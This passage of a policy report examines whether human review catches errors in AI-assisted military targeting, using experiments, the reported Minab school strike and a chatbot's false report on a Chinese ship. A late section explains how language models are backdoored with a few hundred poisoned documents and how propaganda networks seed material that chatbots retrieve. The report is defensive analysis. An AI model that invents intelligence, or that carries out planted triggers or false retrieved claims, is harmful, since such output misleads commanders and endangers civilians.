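A second study, with 485 people, limited some of them to 30 seconds per problem. People who consulted the chatbot and got wrong advice followed it about as often with the limit (72.3 percent) as without it (74.6 percent). This resembles the earlier finding that time pressure did not make pathologists follow wrong AI advice more often. But the limit lowered accuracy across all problems with the chatbot available from 51.9 percent to 38.9 percent, partly because the researchers counted unanswered problems as wrong.

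The same study also supports the case for speed. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3 percent of the problems when it was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. Without the chatbot, participants solved 32.6 percent.

Rewards and feedback helped more than extra time did. A third study had 450 participants, some of whom earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers that they consulted, compared with 20.0 percent in the group without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of the correct ones, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad. But they still followed the chatbot more than half the time when it was wrong.

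Armed forces can reward accuracy, but they rarely get such quick and clear feedback on their strikes. The researchers also introduced the money and the feedback together, so the study does not show how well either would work alone.

### What officers say about trusting AI

Military participants in other studies express conditional trust in AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military draws its generals and admirals from officers like them. They read randomly assembled descriptions of an AI system that the Army used in a large war against an equally strong enemy, then rated their trust in it. They trusted the system more when it was very precise, had a non-lethal purpose, left people some control and was regulated internationally. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024),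 an earlier summary of survey findings, reported that service members questioned the value of teaming with machines in that kind of war.

These are sensible conditions, but the officers rated descriptions and never received a wrong recommendation. The evidence on whether attitudes predict behaviour is mixed. In the Wharton studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, but attitudes to AI made no significant difference in the West Point comparison. An officer who says in a survey that machines need supervision might still accept a polished but false assessment.

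For *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work for three months on simulated command tasks with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. They chose one of five options, read their assistant's advice, and chose again. The assistant advised minimising total deaths, which in this scenario favoured sacrificing civilians to save soldiers.

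After the advice, 48 percent changed their choice, and the share was almost the same for the robot and the human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment does not measure how often people follow wrong advice. It also had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice, and some cadets may have changed their answers because being asked repeatedly seemed to invite a change. Still, the results suggest that advice can alter judgements about whose lives matter more, and that human advisers can be just as influential as robots.

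### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Two older military disasters show that following and rejecting automated information can both be fatal. In the one that Kahn and colleagues cite, the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode correct data and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The system's data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They may have misread the data because they expected an attack, so the case does not prove that they distrusted computers in general.

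The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 made the opposite error by relying on a wrong identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of simultaneous human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and the organisation's established practice of favouring automatic settings had already encouraged the crews to rely on the machine.

A rule telling crews to trust their displays more might have saved the airliner but would have made the Patriot shootdowns more likely, and a rule telling them to trust the displays less would have had the opposite effect. Neither incident gives an error rate, because a disaster doesn't show how many times crews correctly accepted or rejected the same kind of information. To judge a reviewer, a commander needs to know what share of wrong recommendations the reviewer stops and what share of right ones the reviewer stops by mistake.

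### What a catch rate means in practice

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who stops half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones lets 50 errors through and blocks 90 right recommendations. Of the 860 that go ahead, 5.8 percent are wrong, compared with 10 percent without review. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones stopped | Right ones stopped | Errors that go ahead | Good recommendations lost | Share of approvals that are wrong |
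|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Rarely objects | 20% | 7% | 80 | 63 | 8.7% |
| Catches half | 50% | 10% | 50 | 90 | 5.8% |
| Catches most | 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 | 2.4% |
| Objects often | 90% | 40% | 10 | 360 | 1.8% |
| Rejects half at random | 50% | 50% | 50 | 450 | 10.0% |

The reviewer who rarely objects performs about as well as the participants who consulted the chatbot in the first Wharton study. The reviewer who rejects half at random catches as many errors as the reviewer in the main example, but uses no judgement, so the approvals are as likely to be wrong as they would be without review. An army that reported only how many bad targets its officers had stopped could therefore make its review process seem more careful than it was.

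In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". No reviewer in the table fully meets this standard, so a commander has to decide which errors matter more. In the main example, the reviewer rejects 1.8 good recommendations for each error it stops. This does little harm if the targets can wait, because staff can check the rejected recommendations and submit them again. But 1.8 may be far too many if the recommendation is to shoot down an incoming missile.

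The number of good recommendations rejected for each error caught also depends on how accurate the software is. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same reviewer would catch 5 errors and reject 99 good recommendations, or about 20 for each error. Reviewers may also become less alert as software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

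Better software can still be safer overall, even if the person reviewing its output becomes complacent. Suppose the old software makes 100 errors and the reviewer catches half of them, so 50 go ahead. The new software makes only 20, and the complacent reviewer catches a quarter of them, so 15 go ahead. Fewer people are harmed by mistakes, but the improvement comes from the software. The case for calling the reviewer a safeguard is weaker, because the reviewer now prevents 5 errors instead of 50.

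Adding a second reviewer with the same rates would reduce the 50 errors in the main example to 25 and increase the lost recommendations from 90 to 171. This assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If both read the same misleading summary, the second may catch almost none of the errors the first missed.

### An experiment on serving staff

A convincing test would use the targeting analysts, intelligence officers and military lawyers who do this work, and the commanders who approve strikes. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying teams, enlisted leaders, members of other services and officers later in their careers. An armed force could run such an experiment during exercises, using its normal software and realistic target folders for which the organisers know the correct answers.

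The organisers would plant several kinds of error, such as an old photograph, a mistaken match between two buildings or a missing report about a school. The missing report would test for errors of omission, which the aircraft experiments could not measure. Some staff would work without AI, some would record their own judgement before seeing its advice, and others would see the advice first, as they would with a ranked list. The organisers would also randomly assign review times, perhaps one, ten or thirty minutes, and give only some reviewers the original evidence.

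The test should last for weeks, because people who watch a system succeed 500 times may stop looking for its mistakes. Planted errors would also have to be rare for some groups, since reviewers who expect half the recommendations to be wrong will behave differently from those who expect one in fifty. If 200 staff each reviewed 100 folders, a 10 percent error rate would give them 2,000 chances to catch a mistake, more than twice the number in the West Point regression. A 2 percent rate would give them only 400, so that part of the experiment would need more staff or more folders.

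The organisers would compare the decisions of people alone, software alone and both together, counting good recommendations rejected as well as errors approved. If staff with ten minutes and the original images caught most planted errors while rejecting few good targets, much of officials' confidence in human approval would be justified. If staff caught few errors even with thirty minutes, giving them more time would not be enough. If they did well only when they judged the evidence before seeing the software's answer, armed forces would have a strong reason to make their systems show the evidence first.

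## Whether human review catches errors under time pressure

In the 2026 war against Iran, reviewers missed one error and officials caught another late. On 28 February, the first day of the war, US missiles hit a school in the southern city of Minab after several groups of reviewers had accepted the school as a military site. In the spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, and officials found the mistake only when aircraft were already in the air.

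The evidence about both events is incomplete. Satellite images and videos of Minab are public, but the Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the public knows its findings only from what anonymous officials told journalists. The account of the ship comes only from four people who spoke anonymously to CNN.

### The strike on Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, according to officials cited by Bloomberg and then the Hindustan Times. Parents were hurrying there to take their children home. President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missiles, but Iran has no Tomahawks, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Officials told The New York Times (2026) that military investigators had determined within two weeks that the United States was responsible. The government has been slower to say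 so, and on 22 November the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), relaying an article in The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike had still not been named.

Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks this down into 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, an unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and the same figures appear in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a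 US strike* gives a count of more than 100 schoolchildren from a research group that records the names and ages of the dead.

The figure of 168 children may be a misunderstanding, because Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives 168 as the total number of people killed. The prosecutor's breakdown and Bloomberg both put the number of children killed at roughly 120. AFP could not reach the site to check the toll Iran first announced.

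### How the error lasted

The school building once stood inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post and outside experts established from satellite images that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) describes an image from December 2025 in which dozens of children are playing in the yard. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

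A US intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. The analyst recorded the change in a digital tool that was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff then reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

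The database's weaknesses were well known. The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In the mid-2010s, some US target data for Syria was already 10 or 20 years old.

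It is also unclear who should have corrected the entry. Each site in the database is assigned to an agency that must keep its record current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the Minab site was probably the responsibility of either the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which fought the war. The person thought the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the wrong information had passed from the agency to the command, according to Gizmodo's account of the New York Times report.

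Old imagery does not fully explain the mistake. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the separate entrances and the play area were already in place. A reviewer who opened it could have seen signs of a school. Either nobody examined the imagery closely, or a reviewer did but saw what the file had led them to expect.

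### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each would have handled 50 targets at about 29 minutes each. Neither figure measures how long anyone reviewed the school. The United States had been developing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades, so staff had prepared many of the files long before the attack.

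The period between the order to prepare and the first strike is more relevant. Officials told Bloomberg that the collapse of negotiations with Iran had left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets, according to The New Indian Express. They did not say how many days, but three would have given the same 20 teams about 86 minutes per target. In a letter of 13 July (U.S. Senate, 2026), 25 senators objected that the administration had spent weeks planning a war it chose to start, which makes the haste at the end harder to excuse.

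Analysts could not update every record in time. According to Harici's summary of CNN's reporting, they gave priority to moving targets that US forces were likely to strike first and to sites that threatened American troops. Fixed facilities ranked lower, and some of their records were more than ten years old. This order made sense for finding mobile launchers, but it did not address the risk that a building's use had changed. Because the building's coordinates stay the same, an old record can still guide a missile accurately to the wrong kind of place.

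The database displayed alerts that some intelligence was years out of date, and a target could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two of the sources told Cohen that the reason was "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

Here the software raised a valid doubt and people overrode it, which is the opposite of trusting software too much. But a warning that appears on many records does little to help a commander find the dangerous one. In the terms Jovchevski and colleagues use, the alert was an undercutting defeater, while the analyst's 2019 note, which suggested that the building was now a school, was a rebutting one. A commander in a hurry could dismiss the alert as routine, but would have found the note much harder to ignore.

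Nobody has publicly explained why the site's record was still so old if, as reported, staff reviewed the site several times after 2019. They may have looked at it for other purposes without formally updating its entry, or the reviews may have been too superficial to count.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all handled the proposed target. Officials familiar with the investigation said that confidence in the military label remained high throughout. The reviewers apparently all relied on the same entry, so having more of them added little protection. A military lawyer can judge whether attacking a naval facility is lawful, but cannot tell that the site is a school if the file describes it as a naval facility.

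US doctrine includes an optional check, called target vetting, on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field that had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and said he could barely find people for the work as early as 2017.

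Cuts under Hegseth had reduced the Central Command team that looked for danger to civilians from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Even if all ten had divided 1,000 targets among themselves over three eight-hour days, they would have had only about 14 minutes for each.

Fourteen minutes could still have been enough for this target. At ten minutes per site, 21 analysts could check one recent image of each of 1,000 sites in an eight-hour day. This check would require recent images of every site and would miss a clinic in an unmarked building, but it would have had a good chance of revealing a walled school with a playground. Time pressure probably made the error more likely to go unnoticed, but it does not explain why nobody corrected it in the preceding seven years.

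### Old records or too much trust in AI

Officials initially told reporters that AI was unlikely to have caused the strike and that human error was more probable. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. On this account, people maintained the outdated records and missed the changes in the imagery. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not been on a target list before anyone used Maven.

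By September, accounts from inside the investigation were more mixed. Officials told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery had all contributed to the strike. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

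These accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. The first is about where the false information came from, and the evidence points to records that people kept badly. The second is about why nobody caught it, and software can contribute to that failure without malfunctioning. Staff who think a system checks the age of its data may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the data is current, which would be an error of omission.

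Whether the staff were careless depends on what their superiors had told them about Maven. If training or sales material implied that the system checked for outdated intelligence, their expectation was reasonable, and whoever gave that impression is partly at fault. If nobody had promised or tested such a function, they were relying on a safeguard that did not exist. Public reporting does not establish which was the case, or whether the database's alerts appeared on the screens of people who worked in Maven.

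Maven's part in selecting the school is just as uncertain. People familiar with the campaign told The Washington Post that the system had suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and the newspaper could not establish whether the school was among them. One of its sources said that planners had identified the building as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

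A slower process without AI might have made the same mistake, since earlier reviewers had not corrected the entry even when no war was imminent. AI may have had more effect on the size of the attack. A force that can process 1,000 targets for one day will act on more old records than one that can process 200, and more of those records will be wrong unless checking expands at the same rate. The public evidence does not show whether a shorter list would have included the school.

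After the strike, Palantir built new tools for Maven. A source told Bloomberg that the tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target, search for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some staff had wrongly assumed that Maven already did something close to this. Targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times suggested a similar check against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomalies.

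Either check might have caught the Minab error, but only with access to the right material. A tool that searches only the official database would not have found the 2019 note. Palantir and the Pentagon have not published a test of how many outdated targets the new tools catch, or how many valid ones they flag by mistake. Until they do, staff could easily repeat their earlier mistake by assuming that an unflagged target is valid.

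### The Chinese ship

In the second error, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese vessel in the Middle East into an AI chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynet, an Israeli news site that summarised CNN's report, adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

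The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like ordinary intelligence work. Officers normally have reason to trust that format because they expect a trained person to have weighed the sources, but these findings came from a chatbot.

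US forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Military aircraft took off, and two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The remark about war is one anonymous person's judgement of how China would have responded. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

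Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but depends on what the analyst could have checked. If the manifest listed ordinary machine parts and the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without reading the manifest, the description fits. If the manifest was vague or in code, an expert working without AI might have reached the same conclusion. Keating also notes that CNN's report leaves open how officials discovered the error.

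Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who do not ask where their data came from or tell colleagues how uncertain it is. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see its sources. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to these tools may trust them too readily.

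A defender of current practice could fairly call the episode a success. People looked at the evidence, found the mistake and stopped an operation already under way, as a human in the loop is supposed to do. No boarding took place, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

This defence is less persuasive because the mistake was caught so late. The analyst, or anyone who handled the report before commanders acted on it, could have caught it, but in the account CNN's sources gave, nobody did until the aircraft were flying. If the final check was a required step, it would stop similar errors in future, although it came uncomfortably late. If it was someone's last-minute doubt, stopping them depends on the right person being on duty and willing to speak up.

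Other reporting suggests, but does not prove, that catching the error was luck. Officials told CNN that the military had no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations, and that different units follow different safety standards. A boarding operation may still have its own approval rules, which could have triggered the second look. One source said that this was not the only time an AI system had invented credible but false information. If other false reports went unnoticed, the ship is a misleading example of how well human review works, since the public heard about it only because somebody caught the error.

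The available evidence suggests that oversight nearly failed in this case. Only the last check worked, and nobody has shown that it would work again.

### What made someone look again

Contrary evidence existed before both operations began, but it was probably easier to reach in the case of the ship. Officials who doubted the report could compare the chatbot's answer with the intelligence about the manifest. At Minab, the 2019 note was in one system, the target entry was in another, and the school's website was on the public internet. A reviewer had to suspect a problem before searching for any of them.

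The time available is harder to compare, because CNN did not report how long officials had between receiving the report and launching the aircraft. Those officials had only one ship to consider. For the reviewers of Minab, the building was one entry on a list of more than 1,000, in a category that analysts had ranked low for updating. Even with equal time, the ship would have received far more attention.

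The decision to board the Chinese ship was also obviously important. Boarding it over nuclear components could provoke a major power, so an officer about to order it has good reason to ask how solid the evidence is. The Minab target looked routine, though the strike led to more than 150 deaths. Nobody has disclosed what prompted the second look at the ship, but the apparent importance of the decision may have prompted it, and that explanation fits both cases. If so, human review works better on decisions that seem momentous than on those that seem routine.

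A ship boarding also gives commanders more chances to change course than the first wave of a war does. Aircraft on their way to the ship can turn back, and someone can object at each step of the boarding. In a first wave, commanders coordinate hundreds of strikes in advance, which leaves less room for changes. Removing one doubtful building from the list would still have had very little effect on the campaign, but nobody with the power to remove it knew which building was doubtful.

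One remedy is to re-examine a random sample of ordinary targets, using fresh images and sources not in the original file. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong and that a thorough check always reveals the error. A sample of 50 would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one wrong target, and a sample of 200 would have about an 89 percent chance. At an hour per target, checking 200 would take 25 people one working day. A commander who found an error in the sample would have a specific reason to delay strikes on the other targets, unlike one who had only a general warning about old data.

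Checking a sample of 200 would have tested the list as a whole and given commanders a better basis for deciding whether to override the database's alerts. It would not have guaranteed the school's safety, since the sample would have had only a one-in-five chance of including the school.

### Records that would show whether review works

The Minab strike, like the Vincennes and Patriot disasters, is not enough to calculate an error rate. If reviewers had removed 300 wrong targets from the list, they would have caught more than 99 percent of the errors and still missed the school, whereas if they had removed none, their approval would look like a formality. The school may not be the only error, either. A UN-backed mission that found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes examined a second strike from February, in Lamerd, which killed 22 people.

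To judge the review process, outsiders would need to know how many proposed targets reviewers examined, how many they rejected and why, how long they spent on each, and how many alerts about out-of-date information commanders bypassed. For the school, the most useful records would be the history of its database entry and a log of which images each reviewer opened. If reviewers opened a recent image and still approved the target, better training would be the more urgent need. If none of them opened one, the Pentagon should ask whether they lacked time, access or a reason to look.

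Maven's logs could settle much of the argument about AI. They might show whether the software proposed the school or received it from an older list, how highly it ranked the site, and whether it displayed any warning. The Pentagon could publish this information without revealing how it finds current targets, since the site's location and the weapon used are already public.

Some of the usual analysis of the Minab strike may never have taken place. The third stage of a standard damage assessment is a Defense Intelligence Agency review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence, which the agency almost always carries out after a notable strike. Cohen's sources said that the first two stages were complete within a week but that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the third. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. The sources also said that Central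 Command had given only a handful of officers access to interviews with those involved, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have learned from the interviews.

This caution may have had a political reason. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The assessment angered the White House and Hegseth, and the agency's director later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources described the Pentagon after Minab as "in damage control". If officers expect bad news to harm their careers, they have less reason to look for errors after a strike, and later reviewers will have less to learn from.

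In the ship case, the essential records are the manifest, the analyst's questions to the chatbot and its answers. The circulated report would show whether it disclosed the use of AI, and a timeline would show when the aircraft took off and when the first doubts arose. Most importantly, the Pentagon could say who asked for the second look and whether a rule required it, which would show whether a safeguard worked or the error was caught by luck.

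The 25 senators requested the complete Minab investigation, an unclassified version and a plan to prevent a repetition, all by 20 July. Kaine asked how analysts can report doubts about a target and what happens when they do. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the November elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, so the 30 days would not start until the Pentagon declared the report complete.

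## Manipulated data and disinformation from hostile actors

The outdated record behind the Minab strike appears to have been an accident. An enemy who knows that a command relies on AI can try to cause similar errors on purpose by putting false information where the software will pick it up. The enemy may want the command to expect an attack that is not coming or overlook a real one.

| Method | Where it enters | What a reviewer could notice |
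|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Before anyone uses the system, while developers train or adapt it | Very little in a single output. Testers may find strange behaviour, or data of unknown origin. |
| False material planted where a system searches | When the software looks for documents to answer a question | An unfamiliar website, no earlier record of the claim, or several sources with the same details |
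| Physical decoys and altered inputs | At the sensor | A vehicle with no heat, tracks or crew, or a second sensor that disagrees |
| Fabricated audio, video or documents | In the intelligence files, or directly in front of leaders and the public | No original recording, a wrong name or date, or a denial from the supposed speaker |

No public case shows that data poisoning changed a military decision. This does not rule out such attacks, because a command that discovered one would have reasons to hide it, and a command that was deceived might never find out. The false report about the Chinese ship shows how far a chatbot's error can spread, but nothing in the public account suggests that an enemy planted it. However, the chatbot drew partly on public sources, which an enemy can add to.

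### Poisoned training data

Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from websites that anyone can edit or create. An attacker can add documents that teach the model a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular word or phrase. The model behaves normally until that trigger appears, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many documents it takes to poison a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100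 documents, but 250 were enough at every size.

The largest model was trained on about 260 billion word fragments, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of them. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. To reach that share in the largest model's data, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

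The experiment is far from a successful attack on a military system. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is easy to notice, and it may be harder to train a model to give subtly wrong threat assessments. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

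Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker must act first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Inspection is still hard, because the defender would have to find 250 documents among the equivalent of 155 million.

The danger may be greater when a contractor adapts a finished model to a specific task, using far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data used at this stage, training a model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. They note that hostile agents could infiltrate the outside firms that supply such data.

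The officer who reads an AI system's output can do little about manipulated data or disinformation. In Erskine's collection, the law professor Ashley Deeks names data poisoning by another state as one way AI could cause errors in decisions to use force. She proposes strong data security and contracts that let a defence ministry see the data sets and training process behind the systems it buys. Both remedies apply well before the moment of approval.

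### False material where a system searches

Many AI systems search the web or a database before they answer, so an enemy can publish a false article and have a chatbot cite it the next day. Miller explains in *AI Manipulation* that this works on the live web without altering the model. More than 50 companies already sell advice on getting AI systems to cite a client's material, and governments can use the same techniques. Russia is the best-studied case, but 404 Media's *Israel is running a synthetic think tank to influence AI search results* describes an Israeli effort.

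The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims and found that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). UNITED24 Media adds that NewsGuard collected 450 answers, using innocent, leading and malicious versions of each question, and that 56 of the answers linked directly to the network's false stories.

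*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed reply, disputes the figure and the explanation. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating them from Britain and Switzerland for a total of 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited the Pravda network. The researchers object that NewsGuard used obscure questions and counted some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation.

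They attribute most of the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. Almost all of the 34 answers that cited the network were responses to questions about narrow claims that the mainstream press had not covered. This is reassuring for ordinary users, who seldom ask such questions, but less so for intelligence analysts, who often do. An analyst may want to know which brigade passed through a village last night, before any journalist or fact-checker has looked into it. An enemy can also create a void by inventing an event, since nobody else will have written about it.

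Later tests have had mixed results. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated false claims about current events 35 percent of the time, nearly twice the rate of a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. The chatbots had declined to answer 31 percent of the time the year before, but had since gained live web search and stopped declining. Six of the ten repeated as fact an invented remark in which the leader of Moldova's parliament compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

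In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published a test of five models on 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52 percent of answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way, while 16.6 percent could have served the propaganda. At least one of the models was already out of service. A month later, NPR reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that popular chatbots did better, debunking about three-quarters of 30 false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both.

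The researchers chose different claims, models and scoring rules, so the rates do not form a trend. Counting citations is an even looser measure. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026), a memo from an advocacy think tank, found that AI answers about international conflicts usually cite propaganda aligned with US adversaries. But a chatbot can cite an article to reject it, and only four of the 34 answers that cited the Pravda network used its links to support a false claim.

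Demos also found that in 30.9 percent of answers, the model discussed the topic without disclosing that its material came from a sanctioned influence operation. This may be the most troubling result for a military reviewer, because a reader who doesn't know where the material came from has no reason to discount the answer.

Developers can block known propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a model designed to treat languages more equally, excluded the Pravda network and other sanctioned domains from the training data. However, blocking web addresses can miss propaganda posted elsewhere. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025, it began to cite the network's posts on a Russian social media platform. Intelligence staff also need to read enemy propaganda to learn what the enemy wants people to believe, so labelling it clearly would serve them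 better than deleting it.

### Decoys and altered inputs

People deceived sensors long before AI. In 2022, Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Drone operators had spotted the copies and passed on their positions. The decoys changed military decisions because people misread an image, so this case is not evidence that AI was at fault.

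Software can fail where a person would not. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach an AI camera that engineers had trained to recognise people walking. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them, although a sentry would have noticed a moving box at once.

A person could have corrected that error by watching the original video, but not by reading only the software's alerts. Similarly, software may report a decoy as a launcher with high confidence because of its shape, while an infrared image shows that its engine has been cold for days. A reviewer can compare the report with the image only if the system keeps both and the targeting staff can open them.

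An enemy who can view a sensor's output can also learn how to deceive the sensor. James Johnson, a strategic studies scholar writing for the think tank CSIS, recalls that Shiite militia fighters used off-the-shelf software in 2009 to intercept unprotected video from American Predator drones. In his account, they only watched the video, but that would be a good way to test camouflage.

### Fabricated media aimed at leaders and publics

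Some fabrications reach political leaders without passing through the targeting process. In December 2016, a website called AWD News published an invented quotation in which an Israeli defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan in a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, answered on Twitter that Israel had forgotten Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the quotation was fictitious.

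The hoax did not require AI, and there is no sign that either country moved forces because of it. An aide could also have spotted the forgery quickly, because the article attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had left office seven months earlier.

AI has made better forgeries easier to produce. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a manipulated video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Hundreds of thousands of people saw it, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. A reviewer could check the video by looking for the original press conference or asking whether Pakistan's military had published the statement, rather than relying on the face or voice. There is no public evidence that the video affected a military decision.

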